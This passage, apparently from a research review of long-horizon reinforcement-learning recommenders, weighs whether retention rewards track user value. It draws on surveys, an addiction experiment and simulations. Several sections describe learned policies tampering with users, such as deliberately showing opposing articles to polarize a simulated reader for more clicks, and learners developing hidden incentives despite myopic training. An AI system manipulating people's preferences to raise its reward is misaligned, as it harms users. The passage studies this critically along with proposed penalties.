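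The published record probably overstates the typical gain, because companies have little reason to describe systems they didn't launch. The failures that are public, such as LinkedIn's ordinary Q-learning, mostly appear beside a version that worked. Selecting successful results for publication also inflates the estimated gains. With SWIM's margin of error, a policy with a true retention gain of 0.02 percent would look significantly better than the control only if chance pushed the estimate to about 0.04 percent, twice the true gain. Teams that try many variants and publish the best one inflate the estimate further. Xu and colleagues, for instance, settled on α after several rounds of live tests.

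Nearly all these results come from employees of the company that built the system. Outsiders can't rerun the tests, and some papers omit the size of the gain. A launch to all users is some evidence that the company believed its result, since a bad ranker would cost it money. But the launch shows only that the measures the company cares about went up.

Almost all of those measures count behavior. LinkedIn's unfollows and the fall in hidden and reported Pins after Pinterest relaunched its quick-exit penalty partly reflect annoyance, but only when it is strong enough to make someone act. No gain in the table comes from asking users whether they were satisfied or thought their time well spent. This gap is most obvious on Kwai, where the 38.6 percent gain is in money viewers spent, and Li and colleagues don't report whether viewers were glad to have spent it. Google's exploration experiments used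 survey-based estimates of satisfaction at this scale, and a company could do the same when it tests a longer horizon.

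## The case that longer horizons correct engagement proxies

Almost all the live tests measured behavior, which is an unreliable guide to what people value. Someone may click on a headline out of curiosity and regret it, or watch for another half hour because the next video started by itself. By contrast, people decide whether to open the app again tomorrow when they are away from it, with other things they could be doing and some memory of how earlier visits went. If clickbait, repetition or a wasted evening makes them less willing to come back, a policy trained to increase return visits should learn to avoid these, even if nobody has labeled them as bad, while a policy trained to increase clicks may learn to recommend more of them.

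Several groups describe the goal in similar terms. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines that value by users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with experts from seven large platforms and defines retention as a measure of "the active choice to use the platform".

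### Users with inconsistent preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host with a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from an empty bowl whether the guest who ate the chips loves them or wishes the host had taken them away.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives each user two decision-makers. System 2 thinks ahead, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. System 1 is impulsive and just wants the next item. System 2 decides whether to open the app. After each item, System 1 continues automatically with probability p, which they call "moreishness". System 2 can choose to leave only when System 1 loses interest.

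Each item is worth v on average to System 2, until it has had enough. After each item, there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also takes up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. A visit therefore starts with 1/(1−q) items on average that the user wants, each with a net value of v − W. System 1 then keeps the user there for another p/(1−p) items, each of which costs W. This gives

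expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected value of a visit = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If the value is negative, the user doesn't open the app at all.

Take v = 3, q = 0.5 and W = 1. With p = 0, a session lasts 2 items and is worth 4. With p = 0.5, it lasts 3 items and is worth 3. With p = 0.8, it lasts 6 items and is worth nothing, and with any higher p the user quits. A company that tracks session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only p varies, the content that maximizes engagement always gives the user zero value.

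Moreish content isn't always bad, because it may also be more enjoyable for System 2. Longer sessions can also come from a higher q, which is good for the user. Session length alone can't distinguish these cases, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest also looking at how many people use the platform. People differ in what else they could be doing, and those with good alternatives are the first to stay away. In the same example, suppose that W is spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.5 across the population:

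| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Share of people who visit | Items per person, including those who stay away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 75% | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 25% | 1.5 |

Of these three settings, p = 0.8 has the longest sessions, p = 0.5 has the most total use, and p = 0, which is best for users, has the largest share of people who visit. A policy rewarded for total minutes over many weeks would therefore correct only part of the error. Correcting the rest requires rewarding visits instead of minutes.

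Even the number of visitors is an incomplete measure, because it depends on whether a visit is worth more than the alternative but not on how much more. If p = 0 and every minute is equally valuable, content that people gladly watch for an hour attracts no more visitors than content they gladly watch for five minutes.

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), System 2 decides whether to engage with each recommendation and System 1 decides for how long. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), users visit more and more often when the value of recommendations is above a threshold. Otherwise they visit less and less often, and eventually stop.

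### Separating impulse from value by the timing of visits

People can also return on impulse. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate impulsive returns from considered ones by assuming that the effect of impulse fades faster. They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. At time t, the user opens the app at the rate

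λ(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t−t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t−t′)) ]

where μ is a constant base rate and the sum runs over the times t′ of all earlier visits. A session leads directly to α₁ further visits on average through impulse and α₂ through value. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how fast the two effects fade, with β₁ larger than β₂. Each user has two lists of numbers, one for impulse and one for value. Multiplying each list by the average list for the session's items, and rescaling the result, gives α₁ and α₂.

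In an invented example with β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1 per day, a clickbait session has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and a useful session has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4. Each leads to half a visit on average. Right after the session, clickbait raises the visit rate by 1.7 per day and the useful session raises it by 0.8. The two increases are equal after about 11 hours. After a day, the useful session raises the rate by 0.15 and clickbait by 0.07.

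A reward that counts visits would treat a clickbait session and a useful session as equal. A return-time reward, like the one at Kuaishou, would favor the clickbait session because the next visit tends to come sooner after it. To favor the useful session, a system has to learn how long each session's effect lasts.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that this is possible in their model. With enough data, maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the observed visits most probable, recovers both of the user's lists and both decay rates. The main condition is that β₁ and β₂ differ. If both effects faded equally fast, visits would depend only on the sum of α₁ and α₂, so any split between them would fit the data equally well. Once the value list has been recovered, the system can rank items by that list and ignore impulse.

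The proof also requires that the lists for items are already known, that the user sees sufficiently varied content, and that the recommendations stay the same for at least one short interval. Finally, what the system shows can't depend on when the user visited before. Random recommendations would satisfy this condition, but ordinary recommenders violate it because they use the user's history to choose items.

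The researchers tested the method only on simulated users who behave as the model assumes. Ranking by the estimated value list achieved the highest possible value. Ranking by the sum of both lists, which stood in for engagement, achieved little more than half of that, even when impulse and value conflicted only slightly. The method may need a lot of data. One experiment used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. Someone who opens an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that many, although a platform could pool data from similar users.

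The larger difficulty is that the mathematics separates a fast effect from a slow one, and calling the slow one "value" is an assumption. Agarwal and colleagues exclude long-term addiction from their model, so the model would count a lasting habit that the user regrets as value. They also warn that a platform could maximize its daily users by making sessions moreish enough to keep bringing people back.

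### Experiments in which lower quality backfired

Some long experiments fit the argument well. Cunningham and colleagues describe the first two in this table, and Sigerson and colleagues list all four:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group | After one month, most measures of activity were up, with impressions about 0.4% higher | After two years, the group was less active |
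| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, it was higher than in a holdout group |
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, it was higher than in the control group |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining their queries | They came back less often |

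In each case, a short test of activity would have favored the worse product. But these are striking examples. The experts at Sigerson's workshop think that published work overstates such reversals, and most consider them rare. Sigerson and colleagues also cite an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95 percent of the time. A longer horizon may therefore matter mainly for changes to content quality, one of the exceptions the experts named.

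The horizon may also have to be long. The same experts say that a change in content ranking on social media can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect builds up at a steadily slowing rate, only about 15 percent of it appears in the first week. RLUR, with its horizon of about a week, would miss most of the effect.

### Asking people whether they will come back

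Surveys provide a more direct comparison between retention and what people say they value. In 2024, several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention. There was no clear public evidence of this at the time, but two studies from Meta have since provided some.

In *Retentive Relevance*, a paper for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media research, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tested a survey question shown right after a recommended video. It asked how likely users were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. In separate surveys, they asked 76,263 times whether a video was worth the user's time and 58,872 times how well it matched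 the user's interests.

They then tested whether each answer helped to predict if the user would come back and watch videos the next day. The basic model already used the past 28 days of activity, the current day's activity, and facts about the user and the video. The table shows how often each model ranked a user who came back above one who didn't:

| Information in the model | All users | Users with little history |
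| --- | --- | --- |
| No survey answer | 83.0% | 63.0% |
| Likely to return for similar posts | 86.0% | 70.0% |
| Worth your time | 82.8% | 63.2% |
| Matches your interests | 83.8% | 63.5% |

Only the question about returning improved the predictions significantly. This supports the idea that people know something about their future visits that can't be inferred from their clicks. It's weaker evidence that return reflects value, because the question is about return itself. Someone who opens the app every day may answer "very likely" whatever the video was, and that answer would be especially informative for users with little recorded history. The question closest to considered value, whether the video was worth the user's time, didn't significantly improve the predictions.

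For the live test, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict how any user would answer the return question for any video. The ranker raised videos with a predicted chance of a positive answer above 0.76 and lowered those below 0.38. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.004 to 0.056. People skipped 0.19 percent fewer videos, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6 percent. Bakhshi and colleagues report no live result for next-day retention, and they acknowledge that two weeks can't establish longer-run value.

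The other study, Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), describes ranking short videos partly by how well users would say the videos match their interests. When Meta's earlier rules for guessing people's interests identified a match, they were right 48.3 percent of the time, compared with 63.2 percent for the new model. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Retention also improved, but Meta doesn't say by how much.

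Ranking by interest raised retention even though answers about interest barely helped to predict it. These findings are compatible because an answer may add little to a prediction based on a month of behavior, while showing people more videos they like still makes them somewhat more likely to return.

Both live tests changed the ranking toward what people say they want and found more visits or better retention. The case for longer horizons depends on the reverse, that a system trained to increase retention will give people more of what they want. This doesn't follow, because better recommendations are only one way to increase retention. A company that surveyed users to check would probably have to ask about particular items, since Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes are too small to detectably affect overall satisfaction.

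### Other reasons people come back

A person may return to a platform because they have no good alternative. An A/B test partly controls for this, since both groups have the same alternatives, but it can't help if those are so poor that everyone returns anyway. In the earlier example, if W ranged only from 0.5 to 1, everybody would visit at all three levels of moreishness. Return would then carry no information about which content was better, and the platform could triple session length without losing anyone.

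People also return because their friends are there. *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects* (2026) models views that people find on their own separately from views that follow a share. A company could divide visits in a similar way and credit the recommender only with those that no friend prompted. Agarwal and colleagues don't include effects between users, so their method could wrongly attribute a visit prompted by a friend's message to earlier recommendations.

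Shared links also weaken the idea that System 2 decides when to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when a video appears inside another app, the user may start watching without deciding to visit the platform. Notifications can have a similar effect, and the company controls them. If the same system chooses both recommendations and notifications, it can increase return visits by prompting people more often. To measure returns that users choose deliberately, the company would have to exclude prompted visits or keep notifications fixed.

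Average return time can also mislead because people who leave for good have no return time. Suppose that under policy A, 100 users all come back after two days, while under policy B, 80 come back after one day and 20 never do. The average recorded return time is two days for A and one day for B, so B looks better. If each departure counts as a 30-day gap, B's average rises to 6.8 days and A looks better. If gaps are capped at three days, B's average is 1.4 days and B looks better again. A new experiment may also miss people who left before it began. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short tests include too many highly active users and can leave out anyone who doesn't visit during the test.

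### The kind of platform the argument needs

The argument works best for a service that people open on their own initiative and can easily leave for a good competitor. It also depends on users knowing in advance what a visit will be like. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people estimate the value of a visit accurately, including the time they will lose to System 1. Someone who always expects to watch for ten minutes and stays for an hour will keep coming back even though the visits aren't worth it.

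A podcast app whose rivals carry many of the same shows comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because a listener who is disappointed with its suggestions can switch without losing touch with anyone. A social network that hosts someone's family group and sends them a dozen notifications a day is much further from meeting them. Its retention could rise for years without its recommendations improving.

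## The case that longer horizons make proxy failures worse

The argument for longer horizons assumes that people decide deliberately when to come back. If they come back on impulse, return visits are a bad reward, and a policy trained to increase them will recommend whatever triggers the impulse. A policy that plans ahead can also get more reward by changing what a person wants, which a myopic recommender isn't trained to do. This could happen even with a fairly good reward.

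### Visits that people regret

Suppose useful content brings someone to an app once a day for 30 minutes, while compulsive content brings the same person three times a day for 20 minutes each time and leaves them regretting every visit.

| Measure | Useful content | Compulsive content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes per visit | 30 | 20 |
| Minutes per day | 30 | 60 |
| Return time | 23 hours 30 minutes | 7 hours 40 minutes |
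| Next-day retention | 100% | 100% |
| Minutes per day the user is glad of | 30 | 0 |

A myopic recommender that maximizes minutes per visit picks the useful content, while policies trained to maximize minutes per day or to shorten return time pick the compulsive content. Next-day retention can't distinguish the two kinds of content. In the earlier example of sensational and informative videos, a longer horizon helped because the better content brought people back more often, but here the worse content does.

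Discounting by elapsed time, as in SlateQ's live test, doesn't help either. When visits are eight hours apart, the compulsive content has the higher value whenever the daily discount factor is above about 0.05.

A much longer horizon would help if regret eventually led the person to delete the app. A policy trained to maximize total minutes over 60 days would recommend the useful content if compulsive content made the user quit before day 30. RLUR's horizon is about a week for a typical user, which is too short to account for a departure in the second month. Some people never quit, though, and spend years using an app more than they would like.

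### Evidence on habit and self-control

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure how much social media use is of this kind. They define addiction as habit formation, where use today increases demand tomorrow, combined with self-control problems, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

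To measure habit formation, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the first three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks, 12 minutes a day less.

To measure self-control problems, the experiment included another random group that could set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people usually couldn't raise a limit on the spot. They weren't paid to use the limits, but 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the tool. These results are hard to explain if people open the apps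 only when they have decided a visit is worthwhile.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate is higher than 22 minutes because unwanted use today also strengthens the habit that leads to use tomorrow. It depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how habits fade.

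Participants vary widely around that average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. That 13 percent would look like some of the service's most satisfied users in a log of visits.

The brief also explains that people can overuse a product and still benefit from it. It puts the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year for all American social media users, and cites estimates that a single platform provides them with $50 billion to more than $300 billion of value. About 42 percent of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

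The experiment's participants were volunteers, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys guided people through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective. Short-video feeds have spread since then. More importantly for recommendation, the experiment changed payments and tools but not what the apps recommended, so it can't show how much of the unwanted use comes from recommendations or whether a longer horizon would increase it.

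The experiment suggests how a longer horizon could make proxy failures worse. For every 100 minutes that people cut during the paid weeks, they used the apps about 55 minutes less over the following six weeks. If habits form as easily as they fade, a policy that adds 100 minutes now gains about another 55 later. A policy with a horizon of several weeks counts those later minutes, which a myopic recommender ignores, and so favors habit-forming content. People may be glad of the habit, as Spotify assumes about podcasts, but the extra minutes raise the reward whether or not they are.

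### Why planning ahead can reward changing the user

A habit is one of several ways in which recommendations can change a person. The Bellman equation shows why a policy that plans ahead may favor such changes:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′)

The recommendation, a, affects both the immediate reward and the user's next state, s′. An item that the user dislikes can therefore have the highest Q-value if it makes a high-value state likely enough. V(s′) may be high because the user has discovered a subject they love or because they have become angrier and click more, and the equation does not distinguish between the two.

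Consider a left-wing reader who clicks on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of right-wing ones. Suppose that seeing a right-wing article irritates this reader and multiplies their chance of clicking on later left-wing articles by 1.1. The system can show either kind of article now and will show left-wing articles from then on:

Q(left) = 0.4 + γ × 0.40 / (1 − γ)

Q(right) = 0.1 + γ × 0.44 / (1 − γ)

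The right-wing article gets 0.3 fewer clicks now but adds 0.04 clicks to every later recommendation. A myopic system never gives up immediate clicks to change the reader, but a system with a long enough horizon does. With γ = 0.8, the Q-values are 2.00 for the left-wing article and 1.86 for the right-wing one, so the left-wing article is better. With γ = 0.9, they are 4.00 and 4.06, so irritating the reader yields more discounted clicks. The switch comes at a γ of about 0.88.

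### A simulation of user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether an algorithm would find such a strategy by itself. They define a policy as exploiting "user tampering" if its recommendations sometimes differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences.

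Their simulated recommender shows one user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns 1 for each click, and γ is 0.999. The five users start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
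| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, whenever left-wing or right-wing users see an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles rises by a random factor, up to a maximum of 75 percent. They based this loosely on research in which exposure to opposing views made some social media users more polarized. The system can't observe these chances. Its state contains only the number of articles shown from each source and the number clicked.

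They trained the system with ordinary Q-learning and ran the finished policy 10,000 times for each user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these got few clicks. It then showed mostly left-wing articles, which the user had become more likely to click on. The pattern for right-wing users was the same, but with left and right swapped. The centrist user, whose tastes the system can't change in the simulation, mostly got centrist articles. The policy also followed the three-stage pattern with users whose starting tastes it had not encountered in training.

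The gain can be large in this kind of model. With the invented factor of 1.1, showing the strong-left user seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones yields about 18 clicks, while showing only left-wing articles yields 12.

However, a crude alternative earned about as much as the learned policy. It chose the first ten articles at random and then stuck with the source that had the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the system settled on tampering even though a different policy would have done about as well. But the comparison isn't clean, because ten random articles include three or four from the opposing side on average, so the alternative also accidentally polarizes users.

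The policy in this simulation changes the user without interfering with how the system counts clicks. The clicks are genuine, so checking that the reward is recorded correctly would not reveal a problem.

### Why setting the discount factor to zero may not be enough

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that a system can learn to invest in the future even with γ = 0, so training only myopic recommenders may not be enough to prevent this. They observe that a recommender can make its click predictions more accurate either by modelling its audience better or by changing the audience so that it becomes easier to predict. A learner has an incentive to do something if doing it would improve its score, and they call the incentive hidden if the training method keeps the learner from acting on it.

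Their simplest test for reinforcement learning is a game with two moves. The reward depends on the present move and the previous one:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward now but lowers the next step's reward by 1. A learner that looks ahead should therefore cooperate, while a myopic one should defect. In a recommender, cooperating corresponds to showing an unpopular item that makes the user more valuable later.

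Learners trained by REINFORCE with γ = 0 almost always learned to defect, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated, even though γ was still 0. The replacement step compared rewards that depended partly on earlier moves, so it could favor learners whose earlier moves had raised their later rewards.

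Ordinary product development has a similar outer loop. A company may train every ranker to predict only the next click, run each one in an A/B test for several weeks, and launch those that raise retention. Over many launches, this selects for anything that raises retention, including changes in users' tastes, so setting γ to 0 in training doesn't by itself make the whole process myopic. This is a much weaker search than training a policy directly, because a company can compare only a limited number of rankers in A/B tests.

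Even without an outer loop, Q-learning with γ = 0 cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly gets 0 for cooperating, because it cooperated the time before, and −0.5 for defecting, because it defected the time before. Cooperating can then look as good as defecting. This result is fragile, because it appeared only when Krueger and colleagues started the learner with a particular move and an invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

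They also built a simple news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article on a topic increases a user's interest in that topic, and users become more loyal when the top article suits them. The recommender is a supervised model that predicts clicks. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The audience also changed faster, and typically ended up as a single type of user. Population-based training increased the change in users only among learners with at least 60 percent accuracy, and reduced it among less accurate ones.

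As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes a sacrifice to improve its environment, a competitor gets the benefit, because the learner has already moved. For a recommender, this would mean rotating policies among groups of users. In the game, context swapping reduced cooperation nearly to the level of ordinary myopic training, although small populations with replacement at every step still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. In the news service, it made no noticeable difference to how much users changed. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit that environment, because the copies diverge and come to need different recommendations. Real groups of users would probably diverge in the same way.

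### YouTube's Reinforce system and the New York Times

In June 2019 Kevin Roose published "The Making of a YouTube Radical" in the *New York Times*, about Caleb Cain, a college dropout who watched more and more far-right videos. Cain later turned away from far-right views, again partly through YouTube. According to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube’s ‘rabbit hole’ recommendation algorithm* (2019), Roose's main breakthrough was finding a little-watched recording of a technical talk by a researcher at Google Brain, Google's AI research group.

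The researcher was Minmin Chen, who led YouTube's policy gradient work. Ditum (2019) explains in *How YouTube’s algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers* that Roose's article described a new algorithm called Reinforce, designed to keep people on the site longer by broadening their tastes. The article quoted Chen as saying, "We can really lead the users towards a different state".

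YouTube denied that its recommendations led people to more extreme content. Officials cited internal tests in which people who watched an extreme video then got more moderate recommendations on average, but they declined to share the data, according to a passage from Roose quoted in Hmm Daily's *Shocking YouTube Defense Makes No Sense* (2019). Hmm Daily objects that this doesn't answer the question, which is whether people watching moderate videos get recommendations for more extreme ones. The objection is sound. Most videos are more moderate than an extreme one, so even a system that picked videos at random would pass YouTube's test.

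The published design only weakly supports the idea that Reinforce planned to radicalize people. Reinforce summed rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so training couldn't credit a video for making someone a heavier viewer months later. At most, it could have learned that introducing a new topic leads to more viewing the same day. "State" is also a technical term in reinforcement learning, and YouTube's system updates the user's state after every event. Leading someone to a different state may therefore only mean getting them to watch something unfamiliar.

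YouTube's importance weights broadened the mix of candidates, which fits the goal in Roose's account. But they did this by correcting a bias in the logs, which doesn't require planning to change users.

A short horizon doesn't prevent long-term drift, though. If the system shifts someone's viewing slightly each evening and starts the next day from the new history, the person may end up far from where they began, even though the system wasn't trained to produce that result. Roose's account is compatible with this kind of drift, but one man's viewing history can't show whether it happened, or how much of the change came from recommendations rather than from his own searches and interests.

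### Objections to the simulations

The simulated users are easy to manipulate because the researchers made them so, which makes both experiments better evidence about how algorithms behave than about how people do. Krueger and colleagues write that the changes in their news service occur "by construction", and that the experiment shows only how the training method affects the speed and size of those changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation shows a system can learn to exploit user tampering but reveals less about how this would happen on a real service.

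Myopic recommenders change people's tastes too. In Krueger's news service, the ordinary click predictor also moved users' interests, only more slowly. The comparison between short and long horizons can depend entirely on the assumed psychology. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, only opposing articles polarize people, so a myopic system that knew a left-wing user's tastes would show only left-wing articles and leave those tastes unchanged. If people instead became more extreme by reading their own side, the myopic system would polarize them as a side effect of showing what they like. A system that planned ahead would choose the same articles, so a longer horizon would make no difference. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, this polarization wouldn't count as tampering.

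A real system might also fail to learn these strategies. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner can miss an incentive because it has too little data or capacity, or by chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a table of Q-values because a deep Q-network might have settled on a harmless policy even though tampering yielded more reward. On a real service, the effect of one recommendation on someone's tastes months later is at least as hard to detect as its effect on retention, which companies already find very difficult. This objection is convincing for slow changes in political opinion, but weaker for changes within a session, such as making someone irritated or reluctant to stop, because the rewards arrive within minutes and the logs contain many examples. The objection also weakens as companies collect more data and train better models.

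Noise also makes manipulation harder for the company to notice. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that people's preferences are so complex and noisy that it can be impossible to predict how a reinforcement learning recommender will influence them.

Finally, people want some of these changes. A music service that never changed anyone's taste would be a poor one. Krueger and colleagues write that they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence, and that removing an incentive to change people is different from trying to keep them as they are. In SlateQ's simulation, the policy gained by moving users toward topics with better documents. Whether such a policy helps or harms people depends on whether they would choose for themselves the states it assigns high value. Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating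 and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to build the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable changes into the training objective.

### What researchers have observed in deployed systems

There is good evidence that deployed policies can increase visits and change what people watch, as Google's reward for topic diversity did. Allcott and colleagues' experiment also provides good evidence that many people use social media more than they would choose to. According to Allcott and colleagues' brief, the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. The decision did not concern the effect of a longer training horizon.

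Studies of radicalization on YouTube have tested a different claim, that recommendations lead people to more extreme videos. The University of Pennsylvania's *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* summarizes a study that compared real users with programs that relied only on YouTube's recommendations. The programs ended up with a more moderate selection of videos than the real users did. When viewing switched from partisan to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations adapted quickly and the home page recommendations more slowly.

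This is evidence against a strong pull toward extreme content, at least on average and at the time of the study. But a program has no opinions for a recommender to change, so the study couldn't detect user tampering. The same limit applies to *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, a 2025 audit that used simulated accounts. According to the audit, it is unclear how much systems that optimize for watch time reinforce impulsive preferences.

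The live tests of long-horizon policies at YouTube, Kuaishou, Spotify, Meta and Pinterest don't settle the question either, because their measures would rise whether people valued the extra use or regretted it. The tests also don't show whether a policy gave up engagement early on to make users engage more later, as the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation did.

A company could investigate both questions with existing methods. It could run an A/B test between a myopic policy and a long-horizon one for several months, then give both groups the same recommendations for a while and compare what they choose. A lasting difference would show that one policy had changed people's tastes or habits more than the other, but not whether the change was welcome. The company could also offer both groups a time limit like the one in Phone Dashboard. If more people in the long-horizon group set strict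 limits and kept them, some of that group's additional visits were probably unwanted.

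## Limiting what a recommender can gain by changing its users

A long A/B test can show that a policy has changed people's tastes or habits, but only after the change has happened. Researchers have tried penalties, modified rewards, constraints and shorter horizons to keep a policy from gaining from such changes.

### Penalizing shifts in preference

A company has to predict how a recommender will shift users' preferences before it can penalize the shift. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell, predicts these shifts from ordinary logs. It represents a user's tastes at time t as a vector u_t and each item as a vector x, and their dot product is the item's value to that user. Logs contain slates and choices but not tastes, so a neural network estimates the user's tastes from their history. A choice model,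 which the researchers assume they know, uses those tastes to predict the user's choice from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until its predicted choices match the logged ones.

The researchers test a new policy on simulated users before any real user sees it. At each step, the policy builds a slate, and the simulation samples the user's choice from the network's prediction, then adds the slate and the choice to the user's history. Many such runs show how the policy would shift people's tastes.

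Deciding which shifts are bad is harder. The researchers instead name two paths they consider fairly safe and measure how far a policy departs from them. On one path, tastes stay as they were at the start (u₀). On the other, which they call natural, tastes develop as they would if the recommender picked items at random. The distance from a safe path is

D = Σ E[ x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t^safe ]

where x_t is the item the user chose. D is large when people value what they get much more than they would have with the safe tastes. The penalized policy maximizes

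Σ E[ x_t·u_t + ν₁ x_t·u₀ + ν₂ x_t·u_t^natural ]

with equal weight on all three terms in the experiments. Suppose an item is worth 1.0 by the user's current tastes, 0.1 by the initial ones and 0.3 by the natural ones, for a total of 1.4. An item worth 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 scores 1.9 and wins, although it is less engaging now.

The simulated users started with similar tastes and drifted toward tastes that the recommendations would satisfy more easily. The researchers also made users with certain tastes more predictable, so a recommender could gain more by shifting users toward those tastes.

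| Policy | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon policy produced 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one and concentrated users' tastes in one region. Judged by users' initial tastes, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The myopic policy shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but by less.

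The penalty kept tastes much closer to the safe paths. The researchers call the drop in engagement slight, but the long-horizon policy's engagement fell 30 percent, ending up below that of the ordinary myopic policy. The penalized policy's high sum isn't independent evidence of benefit, because it was trained to increase that sum.

These figures assume full knowledge of how the simulated users change. When the researchers trained and scored policies with the network learned from logs, the penalized policy still scored higher. But the network overestimated the unpenalized policy's sum, at 7.17 instead of the true 3.36, while its estimate for the penalized policy was nearly right. An audit based on this network would therefore have understated the problem with the unpenalized policy.

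The choice of safe paths is also debatable. Without a recommender, people would search and follow their friends' suggestions, which is quite different from browsing a random feed. Someone who discovers jazz through recommendations and is glad of it departs from both paths. The researchers accept that their method will penalize some harmless policies.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a hard limit in place of a penalty. With Δ(t) for the distance between a person's expected preferences under the policy and under a baseline policy, the system must satisfy

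Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

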